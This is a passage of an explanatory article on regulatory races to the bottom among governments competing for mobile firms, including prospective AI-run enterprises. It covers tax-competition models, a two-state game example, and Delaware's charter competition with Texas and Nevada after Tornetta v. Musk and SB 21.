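# Regulatory races to the bottom among governments that host AI-run enterprises

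## How competition can lower protections that every government wants to keep

A race to the bottom happens when governments each loosen a rule or cut a tax to attract mobile firms, and all of them end up below the level each would have chosen without the competition. In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates described how local officials hold spending down because they fear that higher taxes will drive business away, and how no town gains an edge when every town does the same. Economists and lawyers have since applied the idea to pollution limits, welfare benefits, labor standards and company law. A race to the bottom is one form of regulatory competition, in which governments consider where firms will locate or register when they set rules. Such competition can lower standards, leave them unchanged or raise them, and one well-established school of economics expects it to improve government.

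Governments have begun to compete for AI-run enterprises, companies in which AI systems make the day-to-day decisions with few or no human managers or employees, though humans may still own them. An online shop comes close to this definition if software sets the prices, orders the stock and answers customers while the founder checks in once a month, but a bank that gives its analysts an AI assistant is far from it. As of 2026, fully AI-run enterprises exist mainly in draft laws and forecasts. Delaware has a draft law for companies managed by an AI agent, and Argentina has a bill for companies without human managers. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, an opinion piece on where AI businesses will settle, suggests only that firms made up entirely of AIs may appear in some industries. Companies in which AI agents do some of the work under human managers are already common.

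If governments compete for AI-run firms as they have competed for car plants and holding companies, they could weaken labor laws on hours, dismissal, and workplace safety. They could also cut welfare spending, which depends on taxes from firms and their employees, and loosen the rules on companies' liability for harm, disclosure, and the safety of their systems.

### What moves when a company moves

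A company's legal registration, taxable profit and physical operations can be in three different places. The company can move its registration, or charter, to another jurisdiction with a vote and a filing, as Tesla and SpaceX did when they moved theirs from Delaware to Texas. This doesn't require moving a factory. A group can move profit through bookkeeping, for example by letting a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its patents and charge the other subsidiaries for using them. Physical operations are the most expensive to move because they involve buildings, machines, power lines, and people and their families.

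Each kind of competition tends to affect different protections. Competition for operations weakens labor and safety rules, because those apply where the work takes place. Competition for profit reduces the tax revenue that pays for welfare. Competition for charters affects managers' duties to owners, disclosure, and limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its debts. If a company injures someone in one state and cannot pay, the law of another state may therefore decide whether the victim can collect from anyone else.

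Headquarters, management teams, shareholders and the need to sell in large markets tie an ordinary company to certain places. Inference Magazine argues that AI loosens these ties. As AI systems do a growing share of a company's work, that share can move between data centers, and the choice of location depends more on computing capacity, regulation and the price of electricity. The piece offers no data, and its argument is partly weakened by the fact that computing capacity and cheap power are themselves fixed in place. A company can shift its AI agents overnight to an existing data center, but it cannot move the data center, so governments will compete hardest before construction starts.

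Governments also compete on more than tax rates. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes governments using AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law against one another to promote national interests, while companies try to influence the competition. He expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though he expects the high stakes to make this harder.

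### The basic model of tax competition

Economists began to formalize Oates's description in the mid-1980s. *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) presents the simplest model, a country of many identical regions. The country has a fixed amount of capital, which moves freely between regions and so earns the same after-tax return everywhere. Each region is too small to affect that return. Each also has something that cannot move, which in this model is land. Each region's government wants exactly what its residents want, and it pays for public services mainly by taxing the capital within its borders.

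Suppose one region raises its tax to improve its schools. Investors will not accept less than they can earn next door, so capital leaves until what remains is productive enough to pay the tax and still earn the common return. The investors lose nothing. The residents pay for the schools through lower land rents (or lower wages, if labor is the factor that stays put), and they pay more than the schools cost, because the capital that left has taken its tax payments with it. Wilson, in *Theories of Tax Competition*, a survey of the field from 1999, writes the government's rule as

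MB = MC − t × ΔK

MB is what residents would pay for one more unit of public services, and MC is what that unit costs to produce. The tax on each unit of capital is t, and ΔK is the change in the region's capital caused by the tax rise that funds the extra unit. ΔK is negative because capital leaves, so the last term adds to the cost. If a service costs $1.00 to provide, and raising the money drives out capital that used to yield 25 cents in tax, the government will provide the service only if residents value it at $1.25 or more. It won't provide a service they value at $1.10, even though that is more than the service costs to produce.

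The region loses the 25 cents, but the country as a whole does not, because the capital that left moved to another region and pays tax there. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that if every region raised its tax by the same amount, capital could not avoid the increase by moving, so it would stay where it was and its owners would bear the whole tax through a lower return. Every region could then have the service at its true cost, but each holds back because it correctly expects to lose capital if it raises its tax alone.

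All the regions in the model are alike, so they all choose the same low tax, and no capital moves. The threat of departure is enough to lower taxes, so a race can occur in the world even when no capital leaves.

Wilson published a model with a more elaborate production side in the same year, and he reports in his survey that the early formal models largely support Oates. The result depends on several conditions, the most important being that governments have to tax capital. If they can use a head tax, a fixed sum per resident that nobody can avoid by investing elsewhere, governments in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model set the capital tax to zero and provide services up to the efficient level. Real governments rarely have that option; Wilson recalls the common view that the poll tax helped drive Margaret Thatcher from office. The result also weakens when regions are few and large, because a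 large region that raises its tax lowers the return on capital everywhere and so loses less capital. It is weaker, too, if people save less when taxes rise, because part of the lost capital then never reaches a rival. When Zodrow and Mieszkowski let the public services go to firms instead of residents, they can no longer rule out an odd case in which less use of the head tax leads to more spending.

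Rules can be analyzed in the same way as taxes. Wilson points out that the tax variable t can stand for any gap between what a unit of capital is worth to the region and what it costs. When that gap is positive, a government has a reason to care about capital leaving, and a safety rule that raises firms' costs will drive some of it out just as a tax does. Unemployment widens the gap because new investment then brings jobs as well as revenue.

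Governments can also compete without changing their laws. Wilson cites work by Helmuth Cremer and Firouz Gahvari on two countries that compete for cross-border shoppers through both tax rates and audits. If the two agree on tax rates, they compete by auditing less. Labor protections could weaken in the same way if a government kept its labor code but cut half its inspectors. Michael Keen and Maurice Marchand argue that competing governments also spend too much on things that make capital productive and too little on things that only residents enjoy.

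### Two states and one protection

A small example shows when the pressure is strong enough to matter. Two equal states each host 50 units of capital, and each unit yields its host revenue of r = 1. Both states have a protection, say compulsory insurance against accidents at work, worth V = 20 to each state's residents. The protection costs firms money, so if only one state drops it, m = 30 units of capital move there from the other.

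| | State B keeps it | State B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps it | A: 70, B: 70 | A: 40, B: 80 |
| State A drops it | A: 80, B: 40 | A: 50, B: 50 |

When both states keep the protection, each has 50 in revenue and protection worth 20, for a total of 70. If one state drops it alone, capital moves there and raises its revenue to 80. The other state is left with 20 in revenue and protection worth 20, for a total of 40. If both drop it, the capital divides evenly again and each state has 50 in revenue and no protection.

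State A does better by dropping the protection, whatever B does. If B keeps it, A gets 80 instead of 70. If B drops it, A gets 50 instead of 40. B has the same payoffs, so both drop the protection and get 50 each, when they could have had 70 each by keeping it. In the end, no capital has moved between them, and each government has lost a protection it valued at 20.

The comparison that decides the matter is short. A state drops the protection when

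r × m > w × V

where w is the weight its government gives to what residents lose, measured against a unit of revenue. In the table w is 1, and 30 is greater than 20. Now let capital be more sluggish, so that only 10 units move. A state that drops the protection alone gets 60 instead of 70, and the race disappears without any treaty, because 10 is less than 20.

If capital is still slow to move but each government cares less about its residents, with w = 0.3, it values the protection at only 6, less than the 10 it gains by dropping it alone. By its own reckoning, each government has 56 when both keep the protection and 60 when it alone drops it, so each drops it. Both then end up with 50, which they themselves consider worse than 56, and their residents lose the full 20. A government with w = 0 would scrap the protection as soon as that was convenient, even without a rival, so competition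 would not be the cause.

The example leaves out a lot. It treats the protection as all or nothing, whereas real governments weaken protections little by little. It lets the states choose only once, but states that meet year after year can keep each other from lowering protections by threatening to retaliate. It also assumes that firms dislike the protection. Some rules attract firms, most obviously those that make courts reliable, and for those rules m has the opposite sign.

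The first effect of AI-run enterprises would be to make business more mobile, if Inference Magazine is right about how easily their work can move. They might also lead governments to give workers less weight. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions that no longer need people, worry that this would happen because a government that gets its revenue from capital has less need of workers who earn and pay tax.

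### The case for competition

In 1956 most economists who worked on public spending thought that no market could determine how much of it there should be. Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* attributes that view to Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson, and disputes it for local services on the grounds that people can move. Families willing to pay for good schools go to towns that provide them, families that want neither the schools nor the expense go elsewhere, and towns that waste money lose residents. Competition between towns then roughly matches spending on schools and parks to what residents want, as a market would.

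Later economists stated the conditions for this to work. There must be many communities, so that none can dictate terms to the people it wants to attract, and each resident must pay a head tax equal to the cost of serving them. The theory extends to firms. If each firm pays a tax equal to what its roads, policing and fire protection cost the community, the outcome is efficient.

In the case of the two states, a firm that pays exactly what it costs its host leaves no surplus. The net value of r is then zero, so r × m is zero however mobile capital is, and neither government has a reason to give up anything to attract more of it. The two theories disagree largely about the size of r. Under one theory, governments can charge firms and residents for what they use. Under the other, governments in practice depend on taxing whatever capital they can keep.

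*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) extended the optimistic argument to regulation. In its model, communities set a tax on mobile capital and a limit on local pollution, and they want capital because it raises wages. If the residents are all workers and decide by majority vote, they choose a capital tax of zero and set the pollution limit where the benefit of slightly cleaner air equals the wages they would give up for it. Laxer limits raise wages, but the people who earn those wages also breathe the air, so they have no reason to accept more pollution than the higher wages are worth to them. The same could hold for a rule on working hours.

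Oates and Schwab themselves found limits to the result. If a community taxes capital for any reason, it also weighs the lost revenue when it sets its pollution limit, which distorts the limit as well as the budget. If only some residents live on wages, the majority may impose a choice that harms the rest. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, adds that the models that find competition efficient assume governments are too small to affect the capital market, don't act strategically toward their neighbors, and can use a full set of taxes and rules. He calls these models restrictive and says that realistic changes to them can undo the result.

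A later reply, *On Efficiency of Decentralized Environmental Regulation*, challenges another part of the argument, holding that decentralized regulation is unlikely to be efficient if permission to pollute acts as a free input that benefits mobile firms. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, calibrated a model of household choice in towns with different kinds of households. In the model, local choice was efficient under head taxes but led to large losses under property taxes.

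A further condition is that the people who choose a rule must be the people who live with its effects. For companies that register in one place and operate in another, this may be the condition that fails most clearly. Oates treats pollution that crosses borders as a separate case, in which local choice tends to go wrong whether or not governments compete. A company's charter can create the same problem. If the company's creditors, customers and accident victims live elsewhere, the state that writes its company law gives their losses little or no weight, so even a small gain in registrations will outweigh them.

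Competition can also be defended without assuming that governments are well-meaning. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1980 that governments left to themselves grow larger than their citizens want, and that the possibility of people and businesses leaving restrains them. If they are right, the two-state example assumes the point in dispute by setting V at 20. Some rules called protections mostly shelter an established industry or an official's budget. For such rules, V may be small or even negative, and residents gain when competition removes them.

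Wilson reports that formal models of the argument gave mixed results, though the governments in these models cared somewhat about voters as well as about their own budgets. He and Roger Gordon built a model in which voters set taxes and self-interested officials decide how to spend the money. When residents can leave, officials have to offer better services to keep the tax base, and waste falls. Tax rates still end up too low, but people are better off than they would be with closed borders.

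Competition can also reassure investors. Eckhard Janeba considers a project such as an oil pipeline, where a single government could tax away the profits once the pipe is in the ground. An investor who foresees this won't build. If the investor puts spare capacity in two countries, each government has to limit its taxes or risk losing the business to the other. Data centers face a somewhat similar risk, so a government that wants to host one may benefit from having rivals.

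The optimists' case is therefore strongest when a protection's costs and benefits stay in one place and the government there can charge firms for what they use. A local noise rule might meet both conditions. The case is weaker for welfare spending, which takes from some residents to give to others, so charges that match what each payer receives cannot fund it.

### Why small states undercut

Small states have a stronger incentive to undercut their neighbors than large ones do. In *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, Kanbur and Keen (1993) studied two countries whose residents can cross the border to shop where sales tax is lower. The smaller country sets the lower rate. When it cuts its tax, it loses revenue on its own few shoppers but attracts others from the large population next door, whereas the large country would lose revenue on all its own shoppers to attract some of the small country's few.

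The two-state example shows the same thing if the states are unequal. Suppose the large state has 80 units of capital and the small one 20, and the protection is worth 32 to residents of the large state and 8 to those of the small one, the same per unit of capital as before. Suppose also that a state which drops the protection alone attracts 30 percent of its rival's capital. Two equal states would both keep the protection, since each would gain only 15 (30 percent of 50) by giving up 20. But the small state gains 24 (30 percent of 80) by giving up 8, so it drops the protection, and its total of capital plus the value of the protection rises from 28 to 44. The large state's total falls from 112 to 88, but it does not follow, because it would give up 32 to win back 24.

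Wilson describes a similar result for capital taxes, from his own work and Sam Bucovetsky's. The large region ends up with the higher tax rate, while the small region draws more capital per worker and pays higher wages. If the regions differ enough in size, the small one is better off than it would be without tax competition, so it has no reason to want the competition to end. In Kanbur and Keen's model, by contrast, a difference in size makes the waste worse and harms both countries.

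In their model, a small country loses if both countries agree to a common tax rate anywhere between the two they had chosen, because a common rate removes the gap that brought in the shoppers. It might accept a minimum rate in the same range, which leaves both countries better off. The governments in the model care only about revenue, so these gains and losses are only in tax revenue.

The link between small size and low tax rates is weaker than two-country models suggest. *Sensitivity versus size* (Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan, 2025) shows that with three or more jurisdictions, a small one may set the higher rate, depending on how many people live near each border. Massachusetts is larger than Connecticut or Rhode Island, but it shares a crowded border with each, so it can win more shoppers with a tax cut than either neighbor can. Among American counties that set local sales taxes, the one with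 the highest rate in its neighborhood is also the most populous in only 16 percent of cases. The paper extends the result to capital and shifted profits, where the cost of moving takes the place of distance from the border. *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices* (Yasar, 2025) lets pre-tax prices differ between the two countries and finds several possible outcomes, including some in which the small country gains from a common rate. Governments undercut when there is a lot of movable business just outside their borders compared with what they already have inside. Small states are often in that position, as is any state with few AI firms of its own.

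### How to tell a race from a change of mind

Ten governments could relax the same safety rule within five years without being in a race to the bottom. New equipment may have made the rule pointless. A recession may have hit all ten at once. One government may have tried a lighter rule, found that accidents did not rise, and set an example for the others. Or Brennan and Buchanan's argument may hold for this particular rule, meaning it was too strict to begin with.

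Evidence of a race to the bottom has to show three things. First, firms respond to the rule, or governments at least believe they do. Second, governments respond to their rivals' policies; economists call this response, when measured, strategic interaction. Third, the rule ends up weaker than the same governments would have made it if capital could not leave. Strategic interaction is the easiest of the three to measure, and people often mistake it for proof of a race, but the data show the same pattern when a government copies a neighbor's good idea as when it fears losing a factory.

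Oates proposes a way to look for a race to the bottom in environmental policy. If states had been relaxing their standards to attract business, air and water quality should have worsened until the national government stepped in, and after that no state should have set standards stricter than the national minimum. He sees a weakness in the second prediction, because no state will exceed a national minimum that is already stricter than its benefits justify, whether or not there is a race.

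The two-state example suggests another sign of a race. Both governments prefer 70 to 50, so both should be willing to sign an agreement binding them to keep the protection. A government that drops a rule while pressing for a common minimum is behaving like one in a race. If it opposes the minimum instead, it has either changed its mind about the rule or, like the small state with its 44, found that it gains by undercutting others.

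Observers can also miss a race that is happening. Standards may rise during a race if voters grow richer and want more protection, while competition keeps the increase smaller than they would have chosen. Firms may never relocate, as in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model. Governments may leave a rule unchanged but enforce it less.

Wilson notes that the hostile and friendly views of competition both predict less taxing and spending where more governments compete, so the size of government can't show which view is right. They differ only on whether the reduction is a loss. Studies he reviewed had trouble finding even this link. Oates thought how large a race was mattered more than whether one existed, and in 2001 he found hardly any estimates of its size. He also doubted that a single national standard, the most likely remedy, would always be an improvement, since it would be too strict in some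 places and too lax in others.

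## Company charters: Delaware and its rivals

Delaware has about one million residents and had 2,287,728 registered businesses at the end of 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. Over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, have their legal home in the state, though most have their offices and factories elsewhere. Moving a charter costs so little that competition for charters should show the effects of mobility more clearly than competition for factories does. Lawyers have argued about those effects for fifty years.

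### How a state earns money from registrations

To form a Delaware company, a founder files a certificate with the state and pays a fee. Each year after that, the company owes a franchise tax, a charge for keeping the registration that does not depend on profit. The tax on a corporation rises with its shares or assets up to a cap, which WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn’t released tax revenue data* puts at $200,000 for most corporations and $250,000 for the largest public ones. Partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs), a simpler form that most small firms choose, pay a flat $300. Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Corporate Franchise Taxes* (2026) lists the other charges: fees for mergers, amendments, dissolutions and certified copies, and a surcharge for quick service. The state also gains indirectly from the income tax its corporate lawyers pay.

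Corporations make up fewer than one in five of the entities registered in Delaware but pay most of the tax collected from those entities. In 2025 corporations paid $1.32 billion and all other entities paid $522 million, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series*. The series puts franchise taxes and related fees at 25 to 30 percent of the state's general fund. That income helps Delaware do without a general sales tax.

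An extra registration costs Delaware almost nothing, because the company doesn't use the state's schools or roads. In the basic model of tax competition, nearly all of what the company pays is surplus, so the government has a strong reason to keep every charter it has.

| Year | Entities at year end | New entities | State revenue, fiscal year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,825,050 | 336,407 | 1,642.8 |
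| 2022 | 1,966,110 | 313,650 | 1,918.3 |
| 2023 | 2,070,347 | 298,165 | 2,058.5 |
| 2024 | 2,157,482 | 289,810 | 2,006.5 |
| 2025 | 2,287,728 | 334,461 | 2,050.4 |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2023 Annual Report*, and the rest come from the 2025 edition. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of entities grew by about 10 percent, but revenue did not grow. Most of the new entities were LLCs, and a thousand LLCs together pay little more than one large public corporation.

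### What a charter lets a company choose

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is registered governs relations among its owners and managers, wherever it does business. If a trucking firm has all its depots in Ohio but a charter from Delaware, Delaware law determines how its shareholders elect directors, which records shareholders may inspect, when they may sue, and what duties the directors owe them. If the firm moves its charter to Nevada, Nevada law governs these matters instead.

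The drivers would notice no difference. Ohio's laws on wages, workplace injuries, pollution, consumer protection and crime still apply to the depots. Federal law on securities fraud and trade unions applies in every state. The choice of charter affects outsiders such as lenders and accident victims mainly through limited liability.

### Who gains from the competition

Suspicion of charter competition predates the modern debate. Blaszczyk recalls in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition* that Justice Louis Brandeis, in a 1933 dissent, wrote that states with the loosest laws had sold charters in a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

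William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, began the current dispute in 1974. Managers have great influence over where a company registers, so a state that wants charters has to please them. It can do so by weakening the rules that stop managers from enriching themselves at shareholders' expense. Ahdieh (2012) describes Cary's target as a "race for the bottom" in shareholder protection. Lynn LoPucki has since extended the worry to companies run by algorithms.

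Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if a state's law let managers take money from a company, investors would notice and pay less for its shares. The company would then find it harder to raise capital, and an outsider could buy it cheaply and replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to choose a state whose law investors trust. Roberta Romano developed this view in the 1980s and 1990s and called state competition the "genius" of American corporate law. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell disagreed with her, but they wrote in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (2002) that most corporate law scholars by then shared her view.

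Lucian Bebchuk argued in 1992 that whether competition among states improves corporate law depends on the rule. Managers and shareholders both benefit from clear filing procedures and quick courts, so competition should improve those. Their interests conflict over takeovers, because a hostile bid may enrich shareholders but leave managers without jobs, and Bebchuk expected states to side with managers. He also expected competition to fail where a rule harms people outside the company, such as its creditors, since neither managers nor shareholders have a reason to ask for their protection.

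All of these arguments assume that states compete. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar called this "a myth" in 2002, because they found that no state apart from Delaware was seriously trying to attract public companies. Bebchuk and Cohen's work supported this view, finding that most companies registered either in Delaware or in the state where they had their headquarters. In *Delaware's Competition* (2003), Roe argued that Delaware had more to fear from Washington than from other states, because Congress can take over any question of company law that becomes important enough. On that view, Delaware's lawmakers have to keep managers content without letting a scandal grow large enough to bring in the federal government.

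### The search for a Delaware premium

If Winter was right, investors should value a company more highly if it is chartered in Delaware, the state that won the competition. Robert Daines tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. A company with $100 million of book assets and a market value of $150 million has a Q of 1.5. Among public companies from 1981 to 1996, those chartered in Delaware had a significantly higher Q, after Daines controlled for size, industry, profitability, investment opportunities and managers' shareholdings. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which fits Winter's account of how investors discipline managers.

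Bebchuk and colleagues looked at Daines's results year by year and found them hard to attribute to Delaware's law. The premium was 12 percent in 1986, 5 percent in 1987, 4 percent in 1991 and 12 percent in 1992, and the two low figures were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The law did not change nearly enough in those years to explain such swings. The critics suspected that the companies that register in Delaware differ from those that register elsewhere. If fast-growing firms prefer the state, for instance, the apparent premium will rise and fall with investors' enthusiasm for such firms.

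*The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian 2002) refined Daines's method and found a smaller premium in the value of Delaware companies, of 2 to 3 percent from 1991 to 1996, and no significant premium afterwards. The published version (Subramanian 2004) limited the finding to small companies. Larger ones, which made up 98 percent of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. Subramanian suggested that Delaware lost its premium once it became clear that its boards could refuse a hostile bid. Another possibility was that managers with more of their pay in shares had come to welcome bids, so takeover law mattered less.

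Later studies have reached different results. *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) covers 16 years of company filings and reports higher values for Delaware firms. *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) looks only at public companies with a controlling shareholder, for which hostile takeovers hardly matter, and finds that from 1996 to 2001 those incorporated in Delaware were worth about 4 percent less than their peers elsewhere. Rhee (2023) finds no premium and concludes that states have never competed on the quality of their law. *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) identifies a weakness in most of these studies: they record whether a company is incorporated in Delaware but do not measure any particular rule.

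Bebchuk and colleagues point out that even a well-established Delaware premium would not show whether competition among states helps investors. Suppose a typical company would be worth 100 if states did not compete. Competition leads every state to favor managers, which lowers the value to 94, but Delaware's experienced judges raise it to 96 there. Researchers would find a Delaware premium of about 2 percent, even though investors would be 4 worse off than if states did not compete. The studies would not measure that loss because they compare Delaware with other states, not with what companies would be worth without competition.

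Bebchuk and colleagues therefore studied which laws attract charters. They compared states by the number of statutes that help managers resist takeovers. California had none, and it kept relatively few of the companies headquartered there and attracted hardly any from other states. States with most or all of the standard statutes did better on both counts. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed extreme versions that lowered their companies' share prices, yet they did not lose charters. These findings are more direct evidence for Cary's view that states race to the bottom than the premium studies are for Winter's view that competition benefits shareholders. But states differ in many other ways, which the comparison may miss.

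Nevada is a harder case for the critics. In 2001 it passed a law that exempted directors and officers from much of their personal liability, the kind of rule Cary would have expected to harm shareholders. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar 2017) finds no convincing evidence that a Nevada charter lowered share prices, and cites a 2013 study in which Nevada firms had a higher Tobin's Q than firms elsewhere, including Delaware. But companies also choose Nevada for their own reasons, so the doubts about Delaware's premium apply to Nevada's.

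### The ruling on Elon Musk's pay

Kahan and Kamar's description of a market with one serious seller held up fairly well for two decades, but it has fit much less well since January 30, 2024. On that day Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's Court of Chancery, struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package in *Tornetta v. Musk*, a Tesla shareholder's suit. Musk held only 21.9 percent of Tesla's shares, but McCormick found that he had controlled the negotiation of his own pay. She therefore applied a strict test called entire fairness, under which the defendants generally must show that both the price and the process were fair.

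Musk told other companies never to register in Delaware, and Tesla moved its charter to Texas in June. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026) reports that Tesla's shareholders voted for the package a second time, but in December 2024 McCormick refused to let that vote revive it and awarded $345 million to the lawyers who had brought the case. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package long after Tesla had moved to Texas.

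Other companies followed Tesla out of Delaware. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, most of them for Nevada or Texas, and five that moved in. The 33 are few compared with the 3,579 American companies of that size on the two main stock exchanges, but they include Dell, Coinbase and Roblox. Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations*, which covers public companies of every size, finds a larger share moving to Delaware. Of about 60 companies that changed their place of registration, half left Delaware and about 30 percent moved there, many of those from abroad.

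Leaving Delaware had also become easier. Until 2022 a company needed its shareholders' unanimous approval, according to Inference Magazine, but now a simple majority is enough. The majority rule matters most where one person holds most of the votes. Of the twelve companies that Analysis Group lists as leaving in the first half of 2026, six had a shareholder with more than a third of the votes, and Michael Dell had 78 percent at Dell. Outside shareholders still have some say at other companies. In June 2026 a proposal to move Archer Aviation to Texas failed with 31 percent in favor.

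The companies give their own reasons. Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, complained of unpredictable outcomes in the Court of Chancery and praised Texas for its efficiency. Companies can make such complaints without wanting weaker rules. As early as 1998, Kamar argued that Delaware's dominance led it to offer law that was too unpredictable and produced needless lawsuits.

### Delaware rewrites its law

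Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which it proposed and passed within weeks. In *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, Khoo and Tallarita (2025) call it the most significant rewriting of the state's company law in more than half a century.

SB 21 mainly changed the rules for deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Suppose a shareholder with 60 percent of a company sells it a warehouse worth $80 million for $100 million. The shareholder gains $20 million on the sale and loses $12 million on the 60 percent stake, for a net gain of $8 million at the other shareholders' expense. Under the old rule, such a deal escaped the entire fairness test only if a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved it. Under SB 21, either approval is enough, unless the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone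 else.

SB 21 also made it harder to question a director's independence and limited the company records that shareholders can inspect before they sue. Under the law, nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder, so Musk, with 21.9 percent, would not have counted as one.

Legislators were hurrying to prevent a larger exodus. The 33 departures can't explain the hurry, because most came after the bill had passed, and even if every company had paid the maximum franchise tax, their leaving would cost the state $8.25 million a year, or 0.4 percent of its revenue from registrations. Governments are rarely open about why they are changing a rule, but officials who supported this statute stressed the need to safeguard franchise revenue, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended it for the state.

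Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the energy company Clearway, challenged SB 21 after the company paid $117 million for assets owned by its controlling shareholder. He argued that the legislature had taken away part of the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to do justice between the parties and had wiped out existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. The law covers past deals as well as future ones, except in cases that were pending or finished by February 17, 2025, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. Once a deal has one of the required approvals, shareholders cannot obtain damages or a court order against it, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

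Texas and Nevada were changing their laws at the same time. *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, 2025) describes the amendments in both states as attempts to compete for charters. Texas had opened a specialized business court in September 2024. In 2025 it wrote into statute the principle that courts should defer to directors' business decisions, and it let companies bar shareholders with less than 3 percent of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf. Tesla was worth $582 billion when it moved to Texas, so 3 percent of it would have cost about $17 billion. By the end of April 2026, Reincorporation Tracker, a research site, had found seven companies using the rule, including Tesla. Nevada widened its protections for directors and officers and began work on a statewide business court.

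Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, has said that SB 21 is working. Registrations of new entities rose 15 percent in 2025, though they were still slightly below the 2021 number. By Analysis Group's count, Delaware's share of large companies going public rose from 77 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. Measured by market value, its share in those six months was only 7 percent, because SpaceX went public as a Texas company at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that in May 2026 the state expected more than $2.1 billion from registrations. The state's official forecasters had projected in March that franchise tax revenue would not grow in the next two fiscal years.

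### A race to the bottom, and for whom

Some companies clearly respond to differences in charter law, and since 2024 three states have responded to one another. It is harder to establish whether this competition has weakened shareholders' protection. SB 21 offers an unusual chance to find out, because investors learned of it on a known date.

Khoo and Tallarita compared the share prices of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with those of the 1,000 largest American companies registered elsewhere, starting on February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. The Delaware companies did 1.4 percent worse, a loss of roughly $700 billion. Share prices fell 1.5 percent more at companies where one shareholder or group held over 15 percent of the votes than at other Delaware companies. They also fell 2.3 percent more at companies with two classes of shares, which usually give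 founders extra votes. Prices had barely moved a few months earlier when Delaware's highest court reaffirmed the old rule requiring both approvals, so investors don't seem to have regarded that rule as a burden.

Two consultants, Aaron Dolgoff and Tiago Duarte-Silva, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed average returns from the bill's introduction to its signing on March 26, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) reports that returns were similar for Delaware companies and others. Over more than five weeks, however, unrelated news can easily hide a difference of 1.4 percent. In Khoo and Tallarita's shorter window, anything else that affected the kind of company that incorporates in Delaware would look like an effect of the bill. But they also found the largest losses where the new rules give insiders the most freedom, and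 a general fall in one type of share would not obviously produce that pattern. Their evidence is stronger, though it rests on a single event.

Research on the companies that moved adds little so far. Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* covers 47 announcements and finds an average price change of −0.22 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sample that small could miss a substantial effect.

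Winter's argument works best when a company first sells shares, because buyers can read its charter and offer less if they dislike the terms, so the founders bear the cost. It works less well for people who already own shares when the rules change. SB 21 applied at once to companies whose shareholders had bought under the old rules, and a controlling shareholder can move a company to Texas over everyone else's objections. Delaware's government has little reason of its own to resist, since most of the shareholders who might lose live in other states and so carry almost no weight in the two-state condition. If there is a race to the bottom, the likely losers are minority shareholders in companies that one person or family controls.

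Fifty years of research on company charters cannot show what happens when states compete over protections for workers and the public, because the internal affairs doctrine keeps wages, workplace safety and pollution out of the contest. Shareholders are also better able than most people to protect themselves. They can sell within seconds, and large funds employ specialists to read the terms, while a warehouse worker who dislikes a new rule has to find another job. Share prices also do not measure harm to outsiders. If a state let companies leave more of their accident costs with the victims, share prices would rise, and the methods that Daines and his critics used would record the change as an improvement in the law.

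## Corporate tax: falling rates and the global minimum

Competition for taxable profit can hurt many more people than competition for charters, including anyone who relies on public services.

Corporate tax rates fell for decades and then stopped falling. The average statutory rate (the headline rate in law) fell from 40.18 percent in 1980 to 23.58 percent in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. Weighted by the size of each economy, the average fell from 46.66 to 26.04 percent. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that also coordinates international tax rules, covers a different set of countries in *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), so its figures are not directly comparable. Its average fell from 28.0 percent in 2000 to 21.5 percent in 2019, and was 21.2 percent in both 2020 and 2026. In 2025, eight countries raised their top rate and five cut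 it.

### Why revenue rose while rates fell

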